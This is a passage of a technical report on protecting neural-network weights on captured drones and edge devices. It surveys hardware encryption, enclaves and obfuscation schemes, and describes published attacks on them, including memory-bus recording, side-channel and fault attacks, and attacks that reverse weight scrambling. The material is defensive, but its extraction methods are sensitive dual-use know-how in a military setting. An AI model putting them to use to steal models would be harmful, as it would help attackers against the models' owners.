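3. The ciphertext *C* arrives, and the engine recovers the weights as *C* ⊕ *S*, the same bit-by-bit addition as in the crypto-ignition key.
4. The engine writes the weights into internal memory that the general-purpose processor cannot read.
5. If the accelerator switches to another task, hardware first overwrites this memory with zeros.

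The keystream has to differ from address to address because trained networks contain many zeros. If the keystream were 0110 everywhere, a weight of 1011 would become 1101, but a weight of 0000 would become 0110. That is the keystream itself, and it would decrypt all the other weights.

The design is fast because it computes the keystream during the memory lookup. On a Jetson AGX Orin, Naskar measured 38.7 nanoseconds for a memory lookup and 12.1 for producing 64 bytes of keystream in software. An engine that started only after the data arrived would reach 38.7 / (38.7 + 12.1), or 76%, of full speed. If the keystream is ready when the data arrives, only the final addition takes extra time, and the calculated speed is about 98.5% of full speed.

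Decrypting the weights in software would be too slow. At 12.1 nanoseconds per 64 bytes, one processor core decrypts about 5.3 GB/s, and all twelve cores of an AGX Orin would reach about 63 GB/s if they did nothing else. Software decryption would also put the plaintext back into main memory.

The headline overhead of 1.6% is a projection, because nobody has built the chip. The two latencies were measured on stand-ins for the proposed hardware, and Naskar describes the modelled speeds as idealized upper bounds. The engine is sized for 22.4 GB/s, which would limit the 4 GB model to about five and a half tokens a second. To reach 80 GB/s, it would need four of the assumed encryption circuits instead of one. Under the paper's assumptions, the four would take up about 0.16 square millimetres and draw a third of a watt, so the larger version looks practical, but it is even further from the hardware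 tested.

Several points in the design need work before anyone relies on it:

- AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so 64 bytes need four different counters, and the published formula gives one. Repeating the same 16 bytes four times would bring back the problem with zeros. Two more bits for the position within the block would fix this and still leave room for a 64 GB model.
- The formula uses the physical address, but the developer encrypts the weights before knowing where in memory they will end up. The software would have to load them at a fixed place, or the formula could use the position in the file.
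- Nothing checks whether somebody has changed the weights. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the weight, which could make the model miss certain targets. Naskar ranks this as the most urgent gap.
- The chip permanently holds the private key that unlocks the model's key, so a captor can still run the model, as with any key sealed on board.

### Memory encryption and trusted execution environments

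Some commercial processors already encrypt everything they write to main memory, using AMD's Secure Memory Encryption or Intel's Total Memory Encryption. The processor creates a key at startup and keeps it inside the chip, so somebody who chills the memory chips and reads them elsewhere gets ciphertext. But the hardware decrypts whatever a program has permission to read, so a captor with root privileges could still copy the weights, as in the Xavier experiment.

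Naskar also argues that this kind of encryption is slow for AI because it handles memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, so an accelerator that needs 128 bytes has to fetch 32 times as much. That comparison is doubtful for AMD's and Intel's products, which switch encryption on or off by the page but encrypt and decrypt much smaller blocks. The better reason to want something like Tessera is that it keeps the plaintext away from the operating system.

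Trusted execution environments can also protect weights while the model runs. They aim to keep data private and computation correct on a machine whose owner the user does not have to trust, according to *TEE.fail*, a Georgia Tech page that introduces an attack on them. On servers, Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a program or a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory. Many phones and embedded boards have ARM's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a secure and a normal side. TrustZone restricts which software can read the secure side's memory but does not encrypt it, so a probe on the memory wires can still read plaintext unless the manufacturer has added encryption.

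Size is also a problem, because a protected area reserved for a 4 GB model would take half the memory of an 8 GB Jetson. The accelerator also has to be inside the protected area, or the software has to send it the weights outside it. Some designs protect only part of the model to save space, which raises the question of what the unprotected part reveals.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas, or enclaves, that SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP create on servers. *Poster: TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes a device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

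The attack needs physical access, control of the server's operating system and a working machine. The recorder captures only one of at least sixteen memory channels, so the team changed the operating system to put the data of interest on that channel. They then extracted the attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them forge attestations for any other computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for protected graphics processors while running the work without protection. They extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on recent AMD servers.

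The memory encryption is vulnerable because it is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer who can't read the data can still recognize repeats. The team could work out a signing program's key by watching which table entries the program fetched.

For a model, forged attestation is probably the greater danger. Weights do not change while the model runs, so seeing the same ciphertext again reveals little about them. But a captor with a platform's attestation key could request the decryption key from the owner's server and receive it on an unprotected computer. The server would refuse only if the owner already knew the platform was missing.

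Chuang and colleagues attacked servers with removable memory modules. A Jetson's memory is soldered in place, which makes it harder to insert a recorder. But if the board's memory isn't encrypted, a captor who reaches the wires can record the data in readable form.

The remedies do not suit a drone. Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix existing processors with an update, and both Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as out of scope. Keeping the software current does not help, because the researchers say the attack works on "fully updated machines in trusted status" (The Hacker News, 2025). Some operators of the affected services have begun checking that their servers are in secure data centres, but this cannot protect a drone's computer once it has come down in enemy territory.

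### Side channels on edge computers

A captor who cannot read the memory may be able to measure the computer while it calculates. The idea goes back to attacks on smart cards in the 1990s, and researchers had extracted weights from simple microcontrollers by 2019.

The method depends on small differences in power use. Suppose a unit starts with a sum of 0 and adds its first weight times an input. If the weight is 2, inputs of 1, 3 and 5 give sums of 2, 6 and 10. In binary these are 0010, 0110 and 1010, so one, two and two bits change from 0 to 1. If the weight is 3, the sums are 0011, 1001 and 1111, so two, two and four bits change. Each change uses a little power, so an attacker who knows the inputs can check which guess better fits the measurements. A weight of 1 would give the same counts as a weight of 2, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. The attacker would need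 later sums to tell those two weights apart.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to extract weights from a graphics processor in this way, using two small Jetson boards as targets. The attack required an opened device with its heatsink removed, a radio probe a few millimetres wide, an identical board to practise on, knowledge of the architecture, and many runs with known inputs.

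| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing, per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Recovered | 9,564 numbers in two layers | 316 numbers in one layer |

The extracted weights are a tiny part of the network, EfficientNet-B0, which has several million. According to *BarraCUDA*, a full extraction is beyond the team's own computers but within reach of a company or state with enough money. At six minutes per weight, extracting 10 million would take one computer 114 years, or a thousand computers in parallel about six weeks. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access.

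The attack has since become faster. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that most current models use. They recovered all 288 weights of one layer with an average of about 100,000 recordings per weight instead of millions, though they chose the inputs to make this easier. They also detected traces of the weights in the emissions of a desktop graphics card one metre away behind glass, but this falls well short of recovering a model. *Kraken* points out that an opponent who can download the base model needs to recover only the adapter, which is much smaller.

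It is tempting to multiply such rates up to a whole network, as in the estimate of six weeks. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, show why this may be too simple. The team includes three of the people behind BarraCUDA. They simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements and counted how many recordings each target required:

| Target | Layers | Recordings for a working copy |
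|---|---|---|
| AES key | | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number grows roughly exponentially with the number of layers, partly because a network discards detail, so inputs to later layers vary less and give the attacker less to compare. Rounding also hides differences. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. Adding 0.001 or 0.003 to a sum of 8 leaves it at 8, so the attacker cannot tell the two contributions apart.

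At the noise level of the BarraCUDA measurements, the simulated attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0 used 12 million recordings to recover the exact values of 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's. The original experiments had used random weights. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that recovering all of a model's exact weights under realistic conditions remains an open problem. Another power-analysis paper, *Guess My Weight* (2026), reports recovering a single weight, which is consistent with this conclusion.

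This is good news for owners, with two reservations. First, the simulations used 16-bit fractional numbers, but models for small boards often use 8-bit whole numbers for speed, and Qaiss and colleagues suggest that models with whole-number weights may be easier to attack. Second, the attacker may not need every weight. When the team kept the layers it had recovered and retrained the rest on similar images, it needed much less data to match the original's accuracy than starting from scratch. Disguises designed against the copy also worked better on the original, so part of a model may be enough for an opponent who wants to hide vehicles.

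Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) describe one partial defence in *No TPU Left Behind*. They worked with Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices whose owners cannot change its hardware. They trained several interchangeable versions of each layer and had the device choose among them at random for each run. Two versions of each of 20 layers give about a million (2²⁰) combinations. For most of the network, leakage fell below the usual detection threshold, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. Each added version makes the model larger and slower. Someone who can read the memory gets all the versions, so the memory must also be encrypted.

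### Faults that open the whole computer

A fault attack briefly disturbs a processor, for example by lowering its supply voltage, so that it skips or miscalculates a step. If that step is the check that blocks unapproved software, the attacker can load their own. A single successful fault may give the attacker root privileges and, on a computer with shared memory, access to everything root can read, whereas a side-channel attack has to collect the weights one at a time.

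In the best-known case involving an AI computer, in 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin used a voltage fault to gain root privileges on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. This let them extract code, user data and cryptographic keys. Tesla had designed the computer for cars it sells to the public, so it was better protected than a hobbyist's board.

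Both Tessera and the Edge TPU defence exclude fault attacks from their threat models. Research papers normally address one problem at a time, but a captor will look for attacks that no defence covers.

### When delay is enough

Every known protection has a gap, so its supporters usually argue that a model needs to stay secret only while it is useful, and that an opponent will not spend more on a copy than the copy is worth. The NSA had much the same aim for its ciphers.

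Keeping the key off the platform strengthens this argument, because many attacks need a restart or a long series of measurements. A platform restarted without the key holds only encrypted weights. The table assumes that the captor has not obtained the key in some other way.

| Attack | Reported effort | What the captor can do if a restart needs an outside key |
|---|---|---|
| Copying shared memory | Root privileges, no special equipment | Copy the whole model, but only by getting root without a restart |
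| Recording the memory bus | Under $1,000, shown on servers | Little at first, since fitting the recorder means switching off. An attestation key might unlock the model later |
| Measuring emissions | 1 to 10 days for part of a model | Go on measuring for as long as the platform stays powered |
| Fault during startup | Physical access, shown on a car's computer | Control the computer, but without the plaintext weights |

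If the key is sealed in a chip on board, the captor can restart the computer as often as they like and may have months to try all four. Keeping the key off the platform therefore still gives some protection after the key has been used, provided that the platform shuts down before the captor can connect another power supply. A captor who keeps the computer running can take it to a laboratory.

Whether the delay is long enough depends on how often the owner replaces the model. If a model is in service for *L* days, the opponent captures a platform on day *c*, and extraction takes *T* days, the opponent can use an exact copy for

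*L* − *c* − *T*

days, or not at all if the result is negative. Take a model with 60 days of service and a capture on day 10. If extraction takes 45 days, the opponent has five days left. But much of that time may go on learning how the computer works. If the same team needs only five days for the next model, also captured on day 10, it has the copy for 45 days.

The case for relying on delay is therefore strongest when the owner replaces the model often, each new model differs substantially from the last, and an opponent has to start almost from the beginning with each captured platform. It also helps if the opponent could train or buy a comparable model for less than the attack would cost. For example, Qaiss and colleagues put the computing cost of their failed attempt on ResNet-18, a network that anyone can download, at over $5,000.

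The argument is weak for models that stay in service for years, and for training data that stays sensitive after the model is retired. It is also weak if a successful attack on one platform exposes all the others, as a flaw in the startup software might. The published attack times are not a reliable lower limit. The cost of recording a server's memory fell from $170,000 to under $1,000, and *Kraken* needed far fewer measurements than *BarraCUDA* on similar hardware.

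### What to demand before accepting a claim

A supplier who claims that the model is protected in use should be able to provide the following, on the hardware that the owner will actually field:

1. A map of every place that holds plaintext weights, and of the software and components that can read each one. It should include the inputs and results of each layer, copies made for debugging, and the accelerator's memory after it switches tasks.
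2. A search of main memory by testers with root privileges while the model runs. The owner knows the weights, so the testers can look for exact matches, and should find none.
3. The model's speed with protection on and off, measured with the real model at its full size. A percentage from a simulation, or from a much smaller model, is only a forecast.
4. A list of the attacks that the threat model excludes, and the name of whatever covers each of them. If side channels, faults and memory probes are all out of scope, the protection is against software alone.
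5. The details behind any leakage test. The usual test compares runs on a fixed input with runs on random ones and computes

   *t* = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/*N*₁ + σ₂²/*N*₂)

   where μ, σ² and *N* are the average, variance and number of measurements in each group. A value above 4.5 in either direction counts as a leak. But *t* grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so a design that scores 3 after 10,000 runs may score 9.5 after 100,000. The supplier should state the number, and it should be at least as many as a captor could collect.
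6. An attempt to build a useful copy. Give a separate team a running platform for a fixed number of weeks and test how well its copy predicts the model's mistakes. The share of weights recovered exactly is a poor measure, since a rough copy may be good enough to design a disguise.
7. A test with altered weights. Change some of the encrypted data in storage and in memory, and check that the platform refuses to run the model.
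8. An account of what one successful attack gives away. If the testers extract one platform's keys, find out whether these open another platform, or let a stranger's computer pass attestation.
9. For any claim based on delay, the time needed for the second platform as well as the first, set against the date when the owner will replace the model.

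## Dividing or scrambling the model so that the captured part is not enough

Protecting every weight while the model runs takes either hardware that nobody has built yet or a large, slow protected area. Many designers therefore leave most of the weights on ordinary hardware, in a form that should be useless by itself, and protect only a small remainder. If this works, the remainder acts like a cipher key, because an opponent who captures everything else still cannot run or study the model.

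The remainder usually goes into a trusted execution environment. Designers put in as little as they can, because running a whole model there can make it up to 50 times slower (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, *No Privacy Left Outside*, 2023). They also assume that nobody can break into the protected area, which is doubtful for a captured platform, given the physical attacks on such hardware. Even if the protected area stays secure, the captor can read everything outside it, record what passes in and out, and download public models for comparison.

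### Protecting only some of the layers

A neural network is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The simplest scheme runs a few layers in the protected area and the rest on the accelerator. The weights of those few layers are kept secret, while layer outputs pass between the protected area and the accelerator.

Zhang and colleagues attacked five published schemes, using three image classifiers and four sets of pictures. Their attack relies on the fact that developers rarely train a model from scratch and usually start from a public one:

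1. Work out the architecture, and download a public model with the same architecture or an equivalent one.
2. Copy the exposed weights into it. The missing parts keep their public values.
3. Show the protected model some pictures and record its answers. The researchers allowed the thief less than 1% as many pictures as the owner had used for training.
4. Train the copy on those answers.

The results below are for ResNet-18 sorting small photographs into ten classes, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

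| What the scheme protects | Scheme | Accuracy of the thief's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 95.9% |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 87.6% |
| The first four layers | Serdab | 93.9% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | Magnitude | 89.9% |
| A random 20% of the layers, with the others multiplied by a secret number | SOTER | 92.6% |
| The steps between layers, with the layers themselves scrambled | ShadowNet | 91.6% |
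| The whole model | | 19.9% |

Across all twelve combinations of classifier and pictures, the thief's accuracy averaged 3.8 to 4.3 times what it was with the whole model protected, compared with 4.3 times with no protection.

Training on private images changes every layer a little, so the exposed layers contain private knowledge, and the public model is a good first guess for the missing ones. To limit the thief to what he could achieve against a fully protected model, the researchers had to put an average of 82% to 95% of the computation in the protected area, depending on the scheme. They estimate that this area works about 30 times more slowly than a graphics processor. With 90% of the work inside, the model would take about 27 times as long (0.9 × 30 + 0.1).

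Choosing the hidden weights more carefully doesn't solve the problem. NNSplitter, a scheme from 2023, searches for a very small set of weights whose alteration does the most damage. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with about 870 million weights, and altered 2,295 of them. The pictures got much worse, but retraining on only 1,000 samples restored the score for matching pictures to captions to its original value. Ahn and colleagues were comparing NNSplitter with their own scheme, so they had an interest in the result. It still shows that the withheld weights can be as small as a cipher key without protecting the model as a key would. Unlike a key, which nobody can learn from examples, an attacker can learn a lot about a missing weight from the surrounding weights and some ordinary pictures.

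### Training the secret part separately

Zhang and colleagues propose a scheme called TEESlice, which divides the model before training it on private images rather than after. The owner takes a public model, leaves its weights unchanged, adds small pieces called slices and trains only the slices on the private images. The owner then removes the least useful slices one group at a time, retraining along the way, and stops before accuracy falls by more than 1%. The protected area runs the slices and the simple steps between layers, and the accelerator runs the public layers.

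A captor who reads the accelerator's memory therefore gets weights that anyone can download. The thief's copy of the ResNet-18 classifier reached 31.4% accuracy, compared with 19.9% when the model was fully protected and 95.9% when it was open. Attempts to tell whether a given picture had been in the training set did no better than chance against TEESlice, but were right about 58% to 70% of the time against the five older schemes. This matters to an owner whose training pictures came from a secret source.

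The data passing between slices and public layers also needs protection, since a captor who sees a slice's inputs and outputs can work out its weights. Before sending an input *h* to the accelerator, the protected area adds random numbers *r*. A public layer *g* only multiplies and adds, so the protected area can remove the effect afterwards:

*g*(*h*) = *g*(*h* + *r*) − *g*(*r*).

The owner can compute *g*(*r*) before the flight because it doesn't depend on what the camera sees. But each *r* is safe to use only once, so a 20-minute flight at 30 frames a second would need 36,000 values of *r* for every public layer, all stored in a form the captor cannot read.

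On a desktop computer, ResNet-18 processed about 8 images a second when it ran entirely in the protected area, 47 to 65 with TEESlice, and 289 without protection. TEESlice was therefore fast enough for a camera that records 30 frames a second, while running the whole model in the protected area was too slow. A drone's computer might be slower than the desktop.

### Scrambling a layer and correcting the result

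Another approach exposes all the private layers in scrambled form. For example, in a layer with two units, unit A might have the weights (2, −1) and unit B the weights (1, 3). Given the inputs 3 and 4, A outputs 2 and B outputs 15.

1. In the workshop, the owner multiplies A's weights by 3 and B's by 2, which gives (6, −3) and (2, 6). The owner then swaps them, so the accelerator gets (2, 6) first and (6, −3) second.
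2. In flight, the accelerator computes 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 30 and 3 × 6 − 4 × 3 = 6.
3. The protected area swaps these results back and divides by 3 and 2. It gets 6 / 3 = 2 and 30 / 2 = 15, the right answers.

If the columns of *W* are the units' weights, *D* holds the multipliers and Π the new order, then the accelerator stores *W̃* = *WD*Π, and the protected area recovers the output for an input *X* as

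*XW* = (*XW̃*)Π⁻¹*D*⁻¹.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units has 16.8 million weights, but its secret is only 4,096 multipliers and one ordering. The very large number of possible orderings does not by itself make the scheme secure, since Shannon's substitution cipher was weak even though it also had a very large number of possible alphabets.

Suppose the owner trained this layer from a public model in which unit A has the weights (2.1, −0.9) and unit B has (0.9, 3.1). Each pair of weights can be drawn as an arrow, and multiplying both weights by 3 lengthens the arrow without changing its direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The scrambled pair (6, −3) has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the public A and −0.18 with the public B, so the thief can tell that it belongs to A. Dividing the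 length of the scrambled arrow by the length of the public A arrow gives an estimated multiplier of 2.94, close to the true value of 3.

Wang and colleagues published this attack, ArrowMatch, in *Game of Arrows* (2025). *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found that five widely used schemes leave the directions intact. Zhang and colleagues had already recovered 95% of ShadowNet's scrambled weights using a public model.

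### Hiding the directions

Wang and colleagues also proposed ArrowCloak, a defence that turns each arrow before shuffling. The owner makes a secret mask *v* by mixing the layer's own columns, then adds a different multiple of it to each arrow. In the example, mixing one part A with three parts B gives the mask (5, 8). Adding it twice to (6, −3) gives (16, 13), and adding it once to (2, 6) gives (7, 14). Both arrows now point more towards the public B than the public A, so the thief can no longer use direction to tell which is which.

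The correction still takes little computation. The accelerator computes 3 × 16 + 4 × 13 = 100 for the masked A and 3 × 7 + 4 × 14 = 77 for the masked B. The protected area computes the mask's own output only once, 3 × 5 + 4 × 8 = 47, and uses it to get (100 − 2 × 47) / 3 = 2 for A and (77 − 47) / 2 = 15 for B.

This left ArrowMatch doing little better than a thief with no exposed weights to work from. But every unit in the layer moves along the same direction *v*, and a real layer has hundreds or thousands of units. Liu and colleagues found that direction with singular value decomposition, a standard way to identify the strongest patterns in a table of numbers. They removed everything along it, matched what was left to the public model and solved for the multipliers. They did this without querying the protected model or using any training data.

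In six tests on models that classify, outline or generate images, or classify text, the researchers matched at least 99.92% of the shuffled columns correctly. Their copies of the classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. In a text classifier, increasing the number of mask directions from 64 to 512 reduced the copy's agreement with the original from 96% of inputs to 48%, but the researchers could still undo 99.98% of the shuffling, and each extra direction adds computation in the protected area.

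ArrowCloak's designers offered a mathematical argument for its security. They wrote the thief's task in the form of "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and have built ciphers on. Liu and colleagues point out that this argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to start from learning with errors and show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem. Writing the thief's task in the form of a hard problem doesn't show that the task is hard, because easy problems can be written that way too.

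### Why the masks have patterns

Cryptographers know how to hide numbers perfectly, by adding random numbers that are just as long. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why this does not work for exposed weights. If the accelerator holds *W* + *R*, where *R* is completely random, the protected area must compute

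*XW* = *X*(*W* + *R*) − *XR*

and calculating *XR* takes as much work as calculating *XW* in the first place. It might as well run the layer itself. Nor can the owner calculate *XR* before the flight, as TEESlice does with its random inputs, because *X* depends on what the camera sees.

A usable mask therefore needs a simple structure, so that removing it takes little computation. For one input to a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, removing a fully random mask takes 16.8 million multiplications, while removing one built from a single direction takes about 8,000. The structure that saves this computation is also something a thief can look for.

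Zhou and colleagues show that the weight transformations in several well-known schemes combine only four operations: shuffling columns, multiplying them, adding a few scattered numbers, and adding a low-rank mask. The Collapse attack worked against the recent schemes ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. It uses the exposed weights, a public base model and less than 1% of the training data.

Collapse also takes advantage of key changes. Designers have the protected area rescramble the weights every few rounds so that a captor cannot collect many observations under one key. Collapse lines up the different versions and combines them to find the mask. Each key change therefore gives the captor another view of the same weights, unlike a key change on a radio, which limits what the enemy can read.

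The same researchers add two operations that mix rows and columns more thoroughly. With these in place, the thief's copy performed, on average, only as well as one made without any exposed weights. The researchers tested the new version only against the original Collapse attack, not one adapted to the new defense, and do not claim that it is secure in general. The evidence for ArrowCloak's security was similarly limited after its first tests.

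### MirageNet

Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, scramble image recognizers by taking each kernel apart. A kernel is a small grid of weights that a layer slides across the picture to look for a feature such as an edge. The owner writes each kernel *W*ᵢ as

*W*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + α₁*P*₁ + … + α*ₖP*ₖ

where the grids *P* are common to the whole layer and *B*ᵢ is what remains. The accelerator stores the *B* and *P* grids, shuffled together with decoys. The protected area keeps the α values, the order and the knowledge of which grids are decoys. It sends out masked inputs, gets back the result for every grid, and combines the real ones.

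The MirageNet tests covered AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on small images, and the owner's accuracy did not change. A thief's copy had on average 0.56 times the accuracy of a copy made only by querying the model, compared with 2.6 times when there was no protection. A sensible thief who found the exposed weights misleading would ignore them and get a ratio of at least 1. The 0.56 average therefore shows that this particular attack went wrong, not that MirageNet is safer than hiding the whole model.

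The published algorithm may also have a specific weakness. The owner subtracts the same mixture of common grids from every kernel in a layer, which leaves the differences between kernels unchanged. For example, subtracting (4, 4) from (2, −1) and (1, 3) gives (−2, −5) and (−3, −1), and the difference between the two is still (1, −4). Shuffling reorders the numbers but doesn't remove such differences. This looks like the kind of shared pattern that Liu and colleagues exploited, though only an actual attack would confirm it.

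MirageNet ran at 69% to 73% of the speed of the baseline, an ordinary combination of an accelerator and a protected area. The speed table covers only AlexNet, and the abstract still contains a note to replace the headline 16% saving with the concrete value.

### LoREnc: removing the strongest pattern

Ahn and colleagues remove the part of each layer that contributes most to its output. Suppose a layer has the columns (3, 1) and (1, 3). The part removed is *L*, with the columns (2, 2) and (2, 2), which leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the inputs 3 and 4, the full layer outputs 13 and 15, while the remainder alone outputs −1 and 1. The missing 14 in each output comes from *L*.

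LoREnc removes the four strongest patterns from each layer of the model and merges them into an adapter for one task. It then splits the adapter into a scrambled part, kept in ordinary storage, and a restoration key, kept in secure hardware. At run time, an authorized device adds the pieces back together. The result equals the original model plus its original adapter, so the owner loses no accuracy apart from rounding error.

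Without the key, the caption score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.267 to 0.118 and its pictures fell apart. The language models GPT-2 and Llama 3 also became useless. The researchers then retrained the damaged image generator as a thief might:

| Pictures used for retraining | Caption score, 4 patterns removed | Caption score, 64 patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.132 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
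| 10,000 | 0.211 | 0.169 |
| 100,000 | 0.231 | 0.187 |

With four patterns removed, 100,000 pictures were enough to recover about three-quarters of the lost score. Removing 64 patterns made recovery harder but increased the time per run on a smartphone by 28%, compared with 0.2% for four. These times come from one block of the model in a standard benchmark program, and Ahn and colleagues do not report the overhead of moving data in and out of secure hardware. The right number of patterns to remove also depends on the model. In Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator, objects such as dogs and aeroplanes remained recognizable until the researchers removed 16 patterns.

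The tests did not include a target recognizer. If one had been trained from a public model, a thief could try replacing the missing patterns with that model's four strongest, which might work better than retraining. LoREnc makes more sense for a model that is not closely related to any public one. Ahn and colleagues claim practical resistance to known ways of recovering weights, not cryptographic security.

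### Holding part of the computation elsewhere

LoREnc's restoration key is still on the device. SLIP, which Refael and colleagues proposed in 2024, had already split weights in a similar way but kept the most sensitive part on a separate secure computer. The two machines run the model together, and the split itself does not reduce accuracy because the parts add up to the original weights. Someone who captures the device gets only the less sensitive part, and the owner can stop the secure computer from responding.

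Of the schemes discussed here, only this one keeps the remainder off the platform while the model runs, but it requires a constant link. If a model has 32 layers and each needs one 20-millisecond exchange, the exchanges alone take 0.64 seconds, so the drone can process at most three frames every two seconds. Bandwidth is also a problem. A layer that outputs 4,096 16-bit numbers produces about 65,000 bits, which would take over six seconds to send at 10,000 bits a second. A fixed sensor with a cable to its base might sustain such a link, but the radio-silent drones over Zaporizhzhia could not.

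The exposed part can still help a thief, as the retraining of LoREnc's damaged model shows. Moving the rest of the model to another building protects it from theft but does not stop anyone from guessing what it does.

### How often designers consider physical capture

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) classified 61 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2025 by the threat each addresses. Of the 44 papers on defences, 27 were mainly about model theft and only 3 mainly about physical attacks. Of the 17 papers on attacks, 2 were about physical attacks. These figures suggest that few teams took a device apart to test their defence, though they do not show how many did.

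One of the three physical defences, GuardiaNN, encrypts the weights in main memory and decrypts them only inside the chip, to stop someone who chills the memory and reads it. More often, the thief in these papers is a phone's owner who controls its software. Zhang, Zhou, Zheng and Ahn and their colleagues all either trust the secure hardware or exclude side channels from their threat models. A good result in such a paper supports the claim that the exposed weights are useless, but it doesn't show whether a laboratory could extract the rest.

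### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption avoids the need for a protected area by letting a computer calculate with numbers that it cannot read. A toy version shows the idea. The owner's key is 101. To encrypt a weight, the owner adds a random multiple of 101, so 2 becomes 2 + 7 × 101 = 709 and −1 becomes −1 + 4 × 101 = 403. The platform has only 709 and 403. For the inputs 3 and 4 it computes

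3 × 709 + 4 × 403 = 3,739.

Whoever has the key divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, which is 2, the correct output of the small unit with weights 2 and −1. (The toy is easy to break. Real schemes also add small random errors, which grow with each calculation, and keeping them under control takes much of the computing time.)

The platform never needs the key, so capturing the platform does not expose the weights. But without the key, it can't decode the result, 3,739. If the rule is to report a target when the output is above 1, the platform can't apply the rule until it has sent the result to someone with the key and received an answer. This requires one exchange per frame rather than one per layer, which might suit a sensor that collects data for later analysis, but not a drone that has lost its link.

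Putting the key in a secure chip on board would let the platform act alone, but a captor could again recover the model's weights. If the captor gave the chip 709 instead of a genuine result, the chip would return 2, the weight itself. To prevent this, the chip would have to check that each number came from running the whole model, which is itself difficult.

Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most platforms anyway. Zhang and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for phones and small devices, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues also doubt that it is practical on them. Speed claims may describe either the number of pictures processed per hour or the wait for one picture. CryptoNets, an early demonstration from 2016, classified about 59,000 handwritten digits an hour on a desktop computer. It processed them in batches of 4,096 that each took about 250 seconds, so a drone that needed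 one answer would have waited about four minutes. Systems have improved a great deal since then, but CryptoNets encrypted only the pictures and used a tiny network with unencrypted weights. Hiding the weights adds work, because after the first layer both numbers in every multiplication are encrypted.

### What theory rules out

With the strongest form of scrambling, a program would still run normally, but someone who had the scrambled copy could learn only what they could learn by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no tool can do this for every program.

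The heart of their proof is a pair of programs that share two long secret numbers, *a* and *b*:

- Program C outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise.
- Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the answer is *b*.

Someone who can only query C will get 0 every time, because they will never guess *a*, so they can't tell C from a program that always outputs 0. Someone who has C's code, however thoroughly scrambled, can give it to D, which outputs 1. The scrambled code therefore reveals something that queries could not. Since this works for every possible method of scrambling, no method protects all programs.

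The proof by Barak and colleagues means that no supplier can truthfully claim its software makes every program unreadable. A good way to scramble a drone's target recognizer might still exist, because the proof relies on programs built for the purpose, which are nothing like a recognizer. The proof also doesn't exclude weaker guarantees, which cryptographers have since found ways to provide, although their methods are far too slow for a neural network. It doesn't apply when part of the program stays in hardware that the captor can't read.

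The other, more practical limit is that a captor with a working device can train a copy of the model by querying it enough times. When Zhang and colleagues protected the whole of ResNet-18, the attacker's copy reached only 19.9% accuracy, but they had limited the attacker to fewer than 500 queries, which is 1% of the 50,000 training images. Such attacks usually take tens of thousands of queries. A drone that processes 30 frames a second could process 500 queries in 17 seconds and 30,000 in 17 minutes. The low accuracy of copies trained this way is therefore partly a result of the experiment's query limit, which does not apply to a captor with a running drone.

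A copy made this way can also help in designing disguises. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack on ten phone apps in which researchers recorded inputs and outputs and used them to train substitute models. The deceptive inputs they designed with these models worked 66.6% of the time. Attacks usually work better with the weights. In other research Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite, attacks succeeded 89% of the time with a readable version of the model and 10% without one.

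Querying a captured platform has limits too. A captor who never shows the drone a fuel tank may not find out that it looks for them. Each query also reveals less if the captor can see only how the platform steers than if it outputs a score for every class. The resulting copy does not necessarily contain the original weights or the traces of training pictures in them. A captor cannot query a platform that is switched off and lacks its key, so the owner can slow copying by requiring a new outside key after a certain number of frames.

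### A test for a key-like remainder

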